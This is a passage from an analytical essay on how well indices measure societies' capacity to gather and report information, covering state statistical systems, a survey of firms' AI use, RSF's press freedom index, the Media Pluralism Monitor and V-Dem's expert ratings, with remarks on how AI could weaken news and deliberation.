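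*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor et al., 2020) presents an index of "information capacity" for 85 states from 1789 onwards. It records whether each state held a regular and reliable census, published statistical yearbooks, kept civil registers, kept population registers and had a statistical agency. A statistical model then estimates the capacity most likely to produce each state's pattern of institutions, giving more credit for those that only advanced states tended to have. Brambor and colleagues found that information capacity rose with extensions of the right to vote but not with increases in political competition. This only partly fits the account of famine, in which competition pushed governments to act on what they knew. A modern state with all five institutions gets the highest possible score, even if it fails to notice important changes in its society.

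### When governments exaggerate

A state may also count accurately but misreport the results. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) looked for such misreporting by comparing reported GDP with each country's brightness at night, which satellites recorded from 1992 to 2013. Economic growth usually makes a country brighter, and finance ministries don't control the satellite data. If all governments were equally honest, a given rise in brightness should go with about the same rise in reported GDP everywhere.

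Martínez found that autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same rise in night-time light. He estimates that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. A true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%, and after ten years the economy would appear to have grown by 31% instead of 22%.

Martínez still finds the gap after allowing for the structure of the economy and the level of development. These adjustments matter because autocracies might turn growth into light differently if, for example, they have more mines and fewer offices. The gap is also larger where governments have more to gain from exaggeration. Poor countries qualify for cheap World Bank loans, so they have a reason not to look rich, and the gap appears mainly once they no longer qualify. A different mix of industries would not easily explain that pattern. The method can show a tendency across many countries,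 but it cannot prove that any one of them lied.

The loss of influence to AI has no obvious counterpart to the satellite, a record that neither the government nor the AI companies control.

### Strong systems under strain

The United States scored 100 for data use in 2019, partly by default. The World Bank's code gives rich countries full marks for poverty figures and debt reporting because the databases it relies on don't assess those countries. These two indicators are worth 8 points of the total score. The SPI's designers wanted to find weak systems, so this is understandable, but it makes the score a poor guide to problems in strong ones.

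In the early 2010s, about nine in ten American households answered the survey behind the unemployment rate, but by 2025 only about two thirds did. This makes the survey less accurate if unemployment is different among the households that don't answer. Suppose it is 4% among households that respond and 5% among those that don't. With a response rate of 90%, the true figure is 4.1%, so the survey's figure is too low by 0.1 percentage points. With a response rate of 67%, the true figure is 4.33% and the error is about three times as large, which is more than the usual monthly change reported in the news. Statisticians reduce the error by giving extra weight to groups that respond less, but they can only do this for characteristics they know about, such as age and region.

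Late replies cause a more visible problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate of the number of jobs before many firms have replied, then revises it. On 1 August 2025 it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. He nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the Bureau, to replace her, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

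The Bureau's career staff kept publishing under an acting commissioner. In September they announced that tax records pointed to 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the Bureau had estimated, a correction of about 0.6%. An office that was shading its figures to please the president would probably not have drawn attention to an error of that size, although much of it dated from his predecessor's term. The greater danger may be a gradual loss of public trust. If people come to believe that a commissioner can be fired over unfavorable figures, they may distrust favorable ones even when nobody has altered them.

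The dismissal had not stopped the Bureau from collecting data, but a government shutdown then did, from 1 October to 12 November 2025. As a result, there is no US unemployment rate or consumer price index for October 2025. The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) filled the gap with the average of the September and November figures.

None of this would change the American SPI score much. The latest results are for 2024, and the total leaves out the dimension on statistical law, which would come closest to covering the dismissal. The scoring rules also make the SPI far too slow to warn that a good system is failing. A country that ran a labour force survey every year and then stopped would keep full marks on that indicator for about eight years, until fewer than three surveys remained in the ten-year window.

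### Counting something new

A country can have every institution on the World Bank's list and still not notice a change that its surveys don't cover. The Bank's Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) give a point for running three business surveys in ten years, regardless of the questions, so adding or removing one about AI would not change the score. The SPI also would not reward a state for finding an unusual data source. eTrade for all, a development partnership, reports that phone records in Kazakhstan showed 2.4 times as many visitors to one resort area as the official figures did, but private data is one of the dimensions the World Bank cannot yet score. The Bank acknowledges a risk that its indicators encourage countries to adopt traditional standards and neglect better new methods.

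The US Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million firms and surveys a different group of them every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, and about 18% of firms answered yes to the new version. By July 2026 the share was 22%.

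Reported AI use more than doubled in under a year, mostly because the wording of the question changed. A firm whose accountant used a chatbot to draft letters could truthfully say no to the old question and yes to the new one. The old series had been rising by about a quarter of a point a month, so very little of the sudden eight-point jump can be real growth.

The change also makes it harder to tell whether adoption is speeding up, which is the most important thing the series could show. There are two simple ways to convert the July 2026 figure of 22% to the old wording. If the new question always adds eight points, 22% corresponds to 14%. If it always multiplies the answer by 1.8, 22% corresponds to about 12.2%. Over eight months, the first method gives growth of half a point a month, double the earlier pace. The second gives a little under 0.3, which is hardly any acceleration. Both methods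 fit the data equally well at the moment of the change.

Statisticians can prevent this by asking one random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for several months, which shows how the gap between the answers changes over time. They cannot repair it later. When Ghana revised its GDP, its statisticians could in principle recalculate earlier years from old records, but nobody can now ask a firm how it would have answered a different question in 2024. The Bureau still had a good reason to change the wording. The old question missed much of what firms were doing with AI, and keeping it would have produced a consistent series that covered a shrinking share of AI use. Any survey that follows a fast-changing technology will face this choice repeatedly.

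Even the new question does not measure AI's influence. A bakery with three employees and a national insurer each count as one firm, and managers can report only the AI they know about. A bakery that uses AI to write its advertisements would answer yes, and so would an insurer whose staff consult a model before deciding claims. The insurer's answer would still be yes if it later let the model decide claims on its own.

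## Press freedom and media pluralism indices

The insurer's decision to let a model settle claims would become public if a reporter found out and an editor was willing to print the story. Press freedom indices measure how safe and free journalists are to do this. The best known is the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) has published since 2002. It scores 180 countries and territories from 0 to 100 and ranks them. Evidence from famines suggests that a free press puts pressure on governments and may also inform them, so a good measure of press freedom would be a useful partial measure of the reporting step.

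### How RSF computes a score

RSF's *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit* (2026) describes the current method for its press freedom ranking. RSF sends a questionnaire in 25 languages to journalists, academics and human rights defenders, and separately counts attacks on journalists and newsrooms during the calendar year. It uses the answers to score five indicators, each from 0 to 100.

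| Indicator | Questions and sub-questions | Main subjects | Most that one question can move the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 35 | Pressure from the state and parties, acceptance of critical reporting | 0.57 points |
| Legal | 26 | Censorship, access to information, protection of sources | 0.77 |
| Economic | 26 | Subsidies, corruption, pressure from advertisers and owners | 0.77 |
| Sociocultural | 22 | Abuse over gender, class or religion, taboo subjects | 0.91 |
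| Safety | 15, plus the count of abuses | Violence, threats, surveillance, loss of work | 0.89 |

The total is the plain average of the five indicators. Safety has a formula of its own:

safety = 2/3 × score from the answers + 1/3 × abuse score

abuse score = 100 / (1 + x)

x = 0.15 × weighted number of abuses / log₁₀(population)

A murder has a weight of 100, a kidnapping or disappearance 50, and a detention between 25 and 50 depending on its length. An arrest, an assault or the closure of a newsroom has a weight of 1.

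Suppose respondents' answers give a country of 100 million people scores of 60 for politics, 70 for law, 50 for economics, 65 for society and 75 for safety. In a year without abuses, its safety indicator is 83.3 and its total is 65.7. If one journalist is murdered, x becomes 0.15 × 100 / 8, or about 1.9. The abuse score drops from 100 to 35, and the total falls to 61.3.

A second murder would worsen the score by less than one point. The abuse score makes up only a fifteenth of the total, so no number of attacks could worsen the total by more than 6.7 points, except by changing the respondents' answers. Population also has little effect, because the formula uses its logarithm. One murder worsens the score by 4.8 points in a country of a million people and by 4.2 in a country of a billion.

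The weights suit an organisation that defends journalists but are less suited to judging whether news gets out. If the same country's government closed fifty newsrooms without hurting anyone, the abuse count would lower the country's total by 3.2 points, less than it would for one murder. Respondents would presumably mark the country down as well, so its score would depend heavily on who they are.

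### Is press freedom at a 25-year low?

In RSF's 2026 press freedom index, Norway came first for the tenth year running and Eritrea came last. The United States fell seven places to 64th. Niger had the steepest fall, 37 places to 120th, while Syria rose 36 places to 141st after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. RSF (2026) reports that the average score is the lowest in the index's 25 years and that the legal indicator worsened in 110 of the 180 countries, partly because governments used national security laws against reporters. It places 52.2% of countries in the two worst of its five categories, "difficult" and "very serious", compared with 13.7% in 2002.

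Reporters Without Borders (RSF) has used three methods to compile its World Press Freedom Index. *Detailed methodology* (2005) describes 50 questions that RSF put to 14 partner organisations, 130 correspondents and other specialists. Under this method, points counted against a country and had no upper limit, and the worst score in 2009 was 115.5. From 2013 to 2021, the scale ran from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). DW Akademie, the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes an 87-question survey from this period that covered six subjects, including pluralism, self-censorship and transparency.

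The present five indicators date from 2022, when RSF advised care in comparing the new scores with those from 2021 (RSF, 2022). The University of Gothenburg's Quality of Government (QoG) database records the results of the three methods as separate variables (QoG, *World Press Freedom Index*).

The category boundaries moved too. A country is now in a "difficult" situation or worse if it scores below 55, whereas the equivalent boundary under the previous method was 65. Of the 180 scores in RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2025* (2025), 90 fall below the new boundary and 121 below the old one. Rajpurohit's *Press freedom index* (2023), an explainer on the Indian news site Newslaundry, still gave the old boundaries a year after the change.

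The list of countries has also grown. RSF ranked only 139 countries in 2002, and 19 of them (13.7%) fell in the two worst categories. Even in 2005, when it ranked 167, it left some out for lack of information, and a country that outsiders know little about is unlikely to have an especially free press. But even if all 41 countries missing in 2002 had belonged in the two worst categories, the share would have been only a third. The longer list therefore cannot explain the whole rise, though changes in method might explain much of the rest.

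Ranks avoid the problem of changing scales, but they cannot show a worldwide decline, because a country can only fall if another rises past it or joins the list above it. They are also hard to compare when the list grows. RSF says that Hong Kong has dropped 122 places since 2002, to 140th, but the 2002 list had fewer than 140 places.

DW's *World press freedom hits new low as authoritarianism rises* (2026) compares scores from 2013 and 2026 and finds that they fell in 163 countries and improved in only 17. The comparison cannot show whether press freedom declined nearly everywhere or the 2022 questionnaire produces lower scores than the old one.

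The editions since 2022 are a better guide, although RSF has added a few questions since then. The average score fell from 55.9 in 2024 to 54.7 in 2025, according to Press Gazette (2025), and fell again in 2026. The two worst categories held 73 countries in 2023, 90 in 2025 and 94 in 2026. A decline under the current method is therefore well supported, at least as RSF's respondents see it. A 25-year low is plausible, but these scores can't be used to measure how far press freedom has fallen since 2002. The 2026 announcement that more than half of all countries were in the two worst categories "for the first time" reflected a small change, since exactly half were in them in 2025.

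### Ten respondents per country

India's government rejects RSF's index, in which India fell from 80th place in 2002 to 161st in 2023 and ranked 157th in 2026. In 2020 the government's think tank, NITI Aayog, claimed that 18 campaign groups, about 150 correspondents, and some researchers and activists answered the questions, and concluded that there was about one respondent per country. RSF told Rajpurohit that this was "totally made up" and that close to ten people answer for each country, or about 1,800 in all. NITI Aayog's figures closely resemble RSF's own account of its method in 2005, so they seem more likely to be out of date than invented.

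Ten ratings is still a small sample. If individual ratings of a country typically differ from their average by 10 points, the mean of ten ratings has a standard error of 10/√10, or 3.2 points, and a margin of error of about six points either way. The United States scored 65.49 in 2025 and ranked 57th. Six more points would have put it 40th, and six fewer 73rd. RSF does not publish margins of error. According to DW Akademie, RSF stresses that its survey is qualitative and not representative, so the usual formula is only a rough guide. By comparison, the index from Safety of Journalists is based on surveys of more than 30,890 journalists in 73 countries, an average of over 400 per country.

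RSF doesn't publish its respondents' names, which is hard to criticise because respondents in Eritrea or China could be imprisoned if they were named. But without the names, outsiders can't check whether a country's ten respondents all know each other, work in the capital or support the same party.

Many differences in rank are meaningless given so much uncertainty. Haiti came 111th in 2025 and Israel 112th, with scores only 0.006 points apart. Germany scored 83.84 in RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2024* (2024) and 83.85 a year later, but fell from 10th to 11th place. Ranks are most volatile in the middle of the table, where scores are close together. The 24 countries from 91st to 114th place in 2025 were within 4.3 points of each other, about as many points as a country loses when one journalist is murdered. Norway, by contrast, could have lost 2.8 points and stayed first.

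### Surprising placings and the charge of Western bias

RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (2026) ranks Qatar 75th, only 11 places below the United States. Conflits' *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), an essay in a French geopolitics magazine, finds this odd because RSF acknowledges that Qatar's media often follow the official line and that domestic politics is a sensitive subject. RSF averages its scores, so a country where reporters are safe and well paid can make up for low marks on political independence. Qatar's rank may therefore follow RSF's rules correctly, but it is a poor guide to whether a Qatari newspaper would report that ministries had handed their decisions to software.

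The essay also objects that the United Arab Emirates, where no professional journalist appears to be in detention, ranks 158th, while Mali, which imprisons journalists, ranks 121st. This is less anomalous than it seems, because a government has little need to arrest reporters who already censor themselves. A measure based only on arrests would give such a government a better score.

In 2023, Belarus ranked four places above India for safety, although it had 46 journalists in detention and India, by Rajpurohit's count, had 12 detained and one killed. If every detention has the lowest weight, the formula gives Belarus an abuse score of about 4 and India about 13. That difference favors India by only three points of the safety indicator, so slightly worse answers about threats and online harassment were enough to put it behind Belarus.

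Critics have accused the index of Western bias since its early years. World Politics Review's *The Reporters Without Borders Press Freedom Index* asked whether it was "EU propaganda" after European countries took the first 14 places in an early edition, and also examined RSF's finances. RSF says that public institutions provide only 20% of its income. In 2026, European countries took the first 19 places. Either a biased panel or a freer press in Europe would produce this pattern. A simple bias towards rich Western countries does not easily explain some other results, however. South Africa, Namibia and Fiji all rank above France, and Ghana ranks 25 places above the United States.

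World Politics Review criticized Reporters Without Borders (RSF) for not explaining in detail how it arrived at its ranks. RSF has since addressed much of this criticism by publishing its formula and weights, although outsiders can't recalculate a country's score without respondents' individual answers.

Conflits argues more broadly that RSF follows a Western tradition of treating the press as an adversary of the state, whereas media elsewhere may also serve stability and national cohesion. This is mainly a disagreement about what the press is for. A newspaper that leaves out unwelcome facts to protect stability is reporting badly, whatever its other merits.

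A better version of the objection is that respondents in different countries may use the same scale differently. A Norwegian journalist may regard a minister's angry phone call as serious interference, while a colleague in a more repressive country may think it hardly worth mentioning. RSF's published formula does not correct for this. V-Dem, which also rates media freedom, tries to do so statistically.

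### Free to publish but owned by a few

Suppose a country has no censorship and no violence against reporters, but three families own all its newspapers and television channels. Its press is free in the sense that the state does not interfere with it. But if all three families have invested heavily in the same AI company, a story that embarrasses the company may never appear, even without official suppression. Media pluralism means that ownership, political views and social groups are varied enough that a story some outlets won't run can still appear in others.

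The Media Pluralism Monitor measures threats to this variety in the European Union and several candidate countries. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, at the European University Institute in Florence, runs it with EU funding. The Monitor has four areas:

- Fundamental protection covers free expression, access to information and the safety of journalists.
- Market plurality covers who owns the media, how concentrated ownership and audiences are, and whether owners and advertisers influence the news.
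- Political independence covers party control of the media, state advertising and public broadcasters.
- Social inclusiveness covers minorities, women, local media and media literacy.

Each area has five indicators, which together draw on about 200 questions. A team of researchers in each country answers them with evidence from laws, market data and other records, and outside experts review the answers that depend most on judgement. The Monitor codes each answer as 0 for low risk, 0.5 for medium risk or 1 for high risk. It then averages answers into sub-indicators, sub-indicators into indicators, and indicators into areas, and expresses the results as percentages. Higher scores are worse, the reverse of RSF's scale. A score of about a third or less is low risk, and a score above about two thirds is high risk. An indicator can't go below 3% or above 97%, because the Monitor's designers did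 not want to claim that a risk was absent or certain.

When data are missing, the researchers have to judge whether the gap is itself a sign of risk. Suppose a sub-indicator has four questions, and three are answered low, medium and high risk. The fourth asks for the largest owners' share of the market, which nobody knows because ownership is secret. The risk is 50% if the researchers leave the question out and 62.5% if they count the secrecy as high risk. The second treatment is better for measuring a society's ability to find things out, because that ability is weaker where nobody can discover who owns the newspapers. But it relies on the researchers to distinguish harmful secrecy from a gap in the statistics.

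In the Media Pluralism Monitor, market plurality has regularly been the area of highest risk and fundamental protection the area of lowest risk, which fits the idea that European media are freer than they are varied. RSF's World Press Freedom Index also covers owners' interests, but only in one of its five indicators, so a country can score well overall even if its media have few owners. Neither index tracks whether individual stories reach the public.

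### What agreement between indices can show

The American organisation Freedom House publishes *Freedom on the Net*, which covers some 70 countries and concerns all internet users, not just journalists. Its analysts answer 21 questions worth up to 100 points: 25 for access (including cost and shutdowns), 35 for limits on content (such as blocking and manipulation), and 40 for users' rights (including surveillance and prison sentences for what people write). Freedom House also had a separate index for the news media, which covered 199 countries and territories according to its *Freedom of the Press Research Methodology* (2017).

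Lee Becker, Tudor Vlad and Nancy Nusser compared Freedom House's press scores with those of RSF and other organisations in *An evaluation of press freedom indicators* (2007). They found that the organisations largely agreed about which countries had free media. Freedom House's scores were also consistent over time, but changed in response to large events such as the end of communist rule in Europe. This responsiveness is the more valuable finding because it checks the scores against events. But the end of communism was about as large and sudden as changes in media freedom get, so it shows little about how the scores would respond to a slow change.

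Agreement between press freedom indices is weaker evidence of their accuracy than agreement between independent measures would be, because the people who produce the scores read the same reports, know the same campaigners and may share the same impressions of a country. Suppose that 60% of the variation in each of two indices comes from real differences in press freedom, 30% from countries' reputations, which affect both indices alike, and 10% from errors peculiar to each index. If these parts are unrelated, the two indices correlate with each other at 0.9, but each correlates with actual press freedom at only √0.6, or about 0.77.

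*Measuring Media Freedom* (Solis and Waggoner, 2021) uses item response theory to combine existing indicators into one estimate. Psychologists developed this method for exams, where a student's ability is hidden but affects every answer. Here, the model treats a country's media freedom as a hidden quantity that affects all its ratings. It gives more weight to indicators that sharply separate free from unfree media systems, and it attaches a range of uncertainty to each country's estimate, which RSF's table lacks. However, the model detects error mainly through disagreement between indicators. If every source overrates a country for the same reason, the estimate will be too high and their agreement will narrow its range.

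### What the indices ask about AI

AI could keep some of a newsroom's reporting from reaching readers without restricting any journalist. A reader who asks a chatbot what the council decided may get a summary of a local newspaper's report that omits the main finding. If enough readers do this, the newspaper may also lose the income that paid for the report. AI can also write articles with no reporting behind them, which are cheap to produce and may look the same as real ones.

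RSF's description of its 2026 questionnaire does not mention AI or either problem, though some of the questions could pick up parts of them. The economic indicator covers pressure from advertisers and business partners, which would include an AI company that pays a newspaper for its archive and expects gentle coverage in return. RSF also revised the questionnaire in 2022 to take more account of digital media. When it presented the 2023 index, it warned about AI-generated content, but the survey result it reported alongside the warning was about disinformation campaigns by political actors, which may or may not use AI.

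The Media Pluralism Monitor is more relevant to news summaries, because its market questions cover how people reach news online and whether digital platforms pay publishers for it. A rise in chatbot use could affect both. Freedom House asks whether governments or other powerful actors manipulate online information, and its 2023 report found that people had used generative AI in at least 16 countries to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence public debate. These questions concern who distributes, pays for or distorts the news, not whether a summary keeps the facts that mattered in the original report.

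RSF could add a question on this, but as a 27th economic question it would change a country's score by at most 0.74 points, even if the country went from the best possible answer to the worst. A few countries might change rank, but the change in score would be far smaller than the uncertainty from having ten respondents.

RSF's index is also slow to reflect changes because it describes the calendar year before publication. A change that began in January 2025 first appeared in it at the end of April 2026. RSF makes exceptions for sudden events such as a coup, a war or an extreme new policy, but a gradual shift of readers from newspapers to AI summaries would not qualify. In 2022, it used these exceptions to update the scores of Russia, Ukraine and Mali.

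Respondents to press freedom surveys might be slow to notice if AI summaries were leaving out parts of journalists' work. Most are experts on pressure from governments, owners and violent groups. Journalists whose work reaches the public only in summary may have no way of knowing what is left out. If respondents also used AI systems to look up the state of their country's media, their answers would partly depend on the technology they were supposed to judge.

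## V-Dem's expert ratings of deliberation and access to information

Political scientists at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden coordinate the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem). It relies on expert coding, in which specialists rate a country on fixed scales and a statistical model combines their ratings. More than 5,000 experts, most of them academics, have taken part. V-Dem designed much of its method to account for the possibility that people in different countries use the same scale differently, a problem RSF's formula does not address. The March 2026 dataset runs to the end of 2025 and has 531 indicators and 251 indices (V-Dem 2026). Many of them concern elections, courts and parties. Those closest to collective epistemic capacity concern how a country argues about policy, how freely its people can speak and find things out, and what happens to political information online.

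### What the experts rate

V-Dem publishes indices for five kinds of democracy, one of which is deliberative. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, describe the deliberative ideal as respectful dialogue based on reasons, as opposed to emotional appeals, group loyalty, narrow interests or coercion. Five questions measure it, all about periods when a country is considering an important change of policy:

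- Do political leaders give reasons for their positions?
- Do they appeal to the common good?
- Do they acknowledge and respect counterarguments?
- How wide a range of people do they consult?
- How widely and independently does the public discuss the matter?

The scale for the first question runs from 0 to 3. Leaders who merely announce that something must be done get 0, those who give bad reasons get 1, those who give one simple reason get 2, and those who give several reasons or a fuller argument get 3.

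Only the last of the five questions is about the public, so a country could score quite well because its ministers argue politely in parliament, even if few citizens follow what they say. Language models now also weaken the question about reasons. They can write a nuanced justification for almost any policy in seconds, so a ministry that stopped deliberating and had software draft its explanations might raise its country's score from 2 to 3.

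A second index covers freedom of expression and alternative sources of information. Its ratings concern censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship, media bias, and how freely people can discuss politics. It overlaps with RSF's index. V-Dem also uses it as one of five parts of its Electoral Democracy Index, alongside clean elections, freedom of association, the right to vote and elected officials. The Electoral Democracy Index is the average of the five parts' product and their weighted mean, in which free expression counts for a quarter.

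The Electoral Democracy Index is calculated partly by multiplying its five parts together, so the same loss of free expression lowers a democracy's score more than an autocracy's. If the other four parts are each 0.95, a fall of 0.1 in free expression lowers the index by 0.053. If they are each 0.3, the same fall lowers it by only 0.013. This makes sense for a measure of electoral democracy, but the free expression index by itself is a better measure of whether people can still find things out.

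The most recent of these ratings come from the Digital Society Survey, which a separate project designed and V-Dem runs on its own system. Facebook helped pay for the first round. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) lists the survey's questions, which experts answer for every year since 2000. Several cover how often the government, the major parties or foreign governments use social media to spread misleading viewpoints or false information. Others cover internet filtering, and separate what a government could block from what it does block. This distinction is useful because a government that blocks no websites now may still be able to start.

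The survey also asks whether a country's major online outlets present major political news in a similar way:

| Rating | How the outlets present major events |
|---|---|
| 0 | In opposing ways |
| 1 | Very differently |
| 2 | Similarly about half the time |
| 3 | Mostly similarly |
| 4 | Similarly, with small differences |

The question measures fragmentation, where people who read different outlets no longer share an understanding of events. AI might well cause the opposite problem. If every newsroom drafted its stories with the same model, outlets would present events more similarly and the country's score would move towards 4. Yang and colleagues treat this narrowing as one of the main ways AI could damage shared knowledge, but on this scale it would look like a recovery from fragmentation.

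A companion question, on whether the major online outlets represent a wide range of political perspectives, might pick up some of the loss. Unfortunately its 2026 estimates are unreliable. V-Dem's model runs several long simulations that should settle on the same answer, and for this question they did not settle, even for the country scores themselves. Mechkova and colleagues advise caution with it. (A question about foreign governments' paid advertisements had a milder version of the problem, which affected the boundaries between ratings and left the country scores fairly safe.)

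None of the survey's questions mentions AI. Some would cover certain uses of it, such as a party flooding social media with generated lies. The questions on false information would not cover a chatbot that misinforms millions of people by accident, because each is about false information from a government or a party.

### From five opinions to one score

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each set of questions in each country, and for the 2026 edition it recruited an average of 5.1. At least three of the five should normally be citizens or permanent residents of the country. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to political parties or senior officials, and it keeps the experts' names secret. Each expert works alone, gives a rating for every year, and states their confidence in each rating on a scale from 1 to 100.

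A plain average of the five ratings would treat a strict expert and a lenient one as if they meant the same thing by a 3. V-Dem instead uses an item response model, the type of model that Solis and Waggoner applied to press freedom scores. It treats the thing being rated, such as the quality of leaders' reasons, as a hidden quantity z on a continuous scale. Expert r perceives z with some error, whose typical size is σ, and gives the rating k if the perceived value falls between two personal thresholds, a lower one (L) and an upper one (U):

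probability that expert r gives rating k = Φ((U − z) / σ) − Φ((L − z) / σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose the true level is 0.6 and two experts, Anna and Ben, both have a typical error of 0.5. Anna gives a 3 to anything she perceives as between 0.5 and 1.5. Ben is stricter, so he gives a 2 between 0 and 1 and a 3 only between 1 and 2. Because of these different thresholds, Anna has a 54% chance of giving a 3 and Ben has a 67% chance of giving a 2, even though they don't disagree about the country.

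Nobody can observe Anna's and Ben's thresholds directly, so the model has to infer them from patterns in the ratings. This is difficult if Anna has only rated Peru and Ben has only rated Norway. Lower ratings from Ben could mean that he is stricter or that Norway's leaders give worse reasons than Peru's.

V-Dem has two main ways of telling these apart. One is to use "bridge coders", the roughly 12% of its experts who rate more than one country over a long period (2.5 countries on average). If Ben also rates Peru, the model can compare him with Anna directly. The other is to use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented countries that contain everything an expert needs to answer the question. If Anna and Ben read the same description and Anna gives it a 3 while Ben gives it a 2, the facts cannot explain the difference. V-Dem introduced vignettes in 2015–16 and has since written them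 for nearly every question its experts answer. They are optional, and experts who agree to do them typically get a random fifth of those available.

The model estimates the country scores, the thresholds and each expert's reliability together. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts from a provisional estimate and revises it using the data. The provisional estimate for a country is the average of its experts' ratings, weighted by their confidence in each rating. Experts whose ratings often conflict with other experts' get a larger estimated error and so have less influence on the result.

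V-Dem estimates a range of plausible values for each country and year, and publishes the middle value with an interval that contains 68% of the probability. A 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide, which matters when judging whether a score has changed. Publishing an interval is a considerable improvement over RSF, which publishes none. V-Dem also releases the experts' individual ratings, without names, for 273 indicators (V-Dem, *Download the data*, 2026). An outsider can therefore see whether a country's score fell because all five experts lowered their ratings or because one of them left.

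Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that, even with these corrections, bridge coding is too sparse to make countries fully comparable. To compensate, they also treat a run of years in which no expert changed a rating as a single year, which gives the few bridge coders more weight. Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using estimates based on three or fewer experts, because one expert's change of mind can move such an estimate more than any real change in the country.

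### Combining deliberation with elections

To score deliberative democracy as a whole, V-Dem combines the Electoral Democracy Index, P, with the deliberative component, H, which summarises the five deliberation questions. Both run from 0 to 1:

DI = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × H + 0.5 × P^1.585 × H

The first two terms count elections and deliberation separately. The third, which carries half the weight, counts deliberation only to the extent that the country also has democratic elections. V-Dem chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with perfect deliberation (H = 1) but only minimally democratic elections (P = 0.5) would score exactly 0.5, which requires P^1.585 to equal one third.

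If the deliberative component falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the effect on the combined index depends on how democratic the country is:

| Electoral democracy (P) | DI when H = 0.6 | DI when H = 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.615 | 0.548 | −0.067 |
| 0.3 | 0.232 | 0.199 | −0.032 |

The combined index can also hide a decline in deliberation. If the first country's electoral score rose from 0.9 to 0.99 while its deliberation score fell from 0.6 to 0.5, its index would rise slightly, from 0.615 to 0.617. V-Dem publishes the deliberative component separately, which is the better series for studying how well a society reasons together.

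Even the component is insensitive to changes near the top of its range. V-Dem first estimates it on an open-ended scale and then converts it to a range from 0 to 1 with the same function Φ. A fall of half a unit in the middle of the open-ended scale, from 0.25 to −0.25, lowers the published component by about 0.20, while the same fall from 2.5 to 2.0 lowers it by less than 0.02. Deliberation can therefore decline considerably in the countries where it is best before the published number changes much.

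Some scholars of deliberation object more fundamentally that V-Dem had to decide what deliberation is before it could score some 180 countries on it. They accept that V-Dem has done this about as well as anyone is likely to. But people keep inventing new ways to deliberate, and a fixed list of questions covers only the forms its designers had in mind. For example, a citizens' assembly chosen by lot might change how a country argues about climate policy but barely affect a rating of how ministers justify themselves. The objection seems right, but it matters more for using the index to guide reform than for using it to detect decline, which requires asking the same questions over time.

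### Have the experts become gloomier?

According to SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (2026), V-Dem finds that global democracy has fallen back to the level of the late 1970s and that nearly three quarters of the world's people lived under autocratic rule at the end of 2025. Political scientists disagree about how much of the recent decline reflects changes in the countries themselves and how much reflects changes in how experts judge them.

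Andrew Little and Anne Meng started the argument with *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), which found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade in indicators that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits. Expert ratings may have declined because experts had read a great deal about the crisis of democracy and begun to rate countries more harshly.

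V-Dem's model would have trouble ruling this out because it gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years. Suppose every expert in the world became stricter by 0.2 on the hidden scale. Vignettes and bridge coders would still correct for the differences between Anna and Ben, but the shared shift would look like a worldwide fall of 0.2 in democracy. V-Dem has checked whether experts' personal characteristics predict their ratings, and the only consistent pattern it found was that people judge their own country more harshly. That is reassuring about differences between experts at a given time, but the check would not detect a mood that affects all of them.

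Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, many of them from V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that objective indicators cover only part of democracy and involve more judgement than the word "objective" suggests. They also found little evidence in V-Dem's own data that experts had become generally more pessimistic.

The first part of the reply is strong, because election results alone can miss a great deal. Suppose incumbents win 70% of elections in two successive decades. In the second decade they are less popular and would have won only 55% of fair contests, but they have learned to tilt the rules. Their win rate is the same in both decades, although democracy has become worse. But if experts reported a decline that no countable indicator ever supported, it would be reasonable to wonder what they were responding to.

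An experiment could test for the suspected bias directly. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of V-Dem's experts to read gloomy articles about the state of democracy, then have the whole group rate the same countries. If the experts assigned the articles gave clearly lower ratings than the others, the suspected bias would be much more plausible.

If the two halves gave similar ratings, the result would be harder to interpret. People who agree to an extra study may be more careful than those who don't, a single experiment couldn't reproduce the effect of reading gloomy news for ten years, and a sample of a few hundred can miss small effects. For example, if researchers split 300 people into two equal groups and take one rating from each person, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 standard deviations, but only about a 14% chance of detecting one of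 0.1. A small bias hardly matters when comparing Hungary with Denmark, but it matters much more for a global average, because averaging more countries doesn't cancel out a bias that all experts share.

On balance, there is little reason to think that the experts' pessimism explains most of the decline V-Dem reports, especially in countries where the fall is steep and the events behind it are well documented. It is less clear whether pessimism explains small changes in the world average.

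The same dispute would arise over any rating of AI's influence, and it would probably be sharper because experts everywhere read about the same AI companies and alarming incidents. After a year of bad headlines, they might lower their ratings of human control in every country, including those where nothing had changed.

### Experts can rate only what they have noticed

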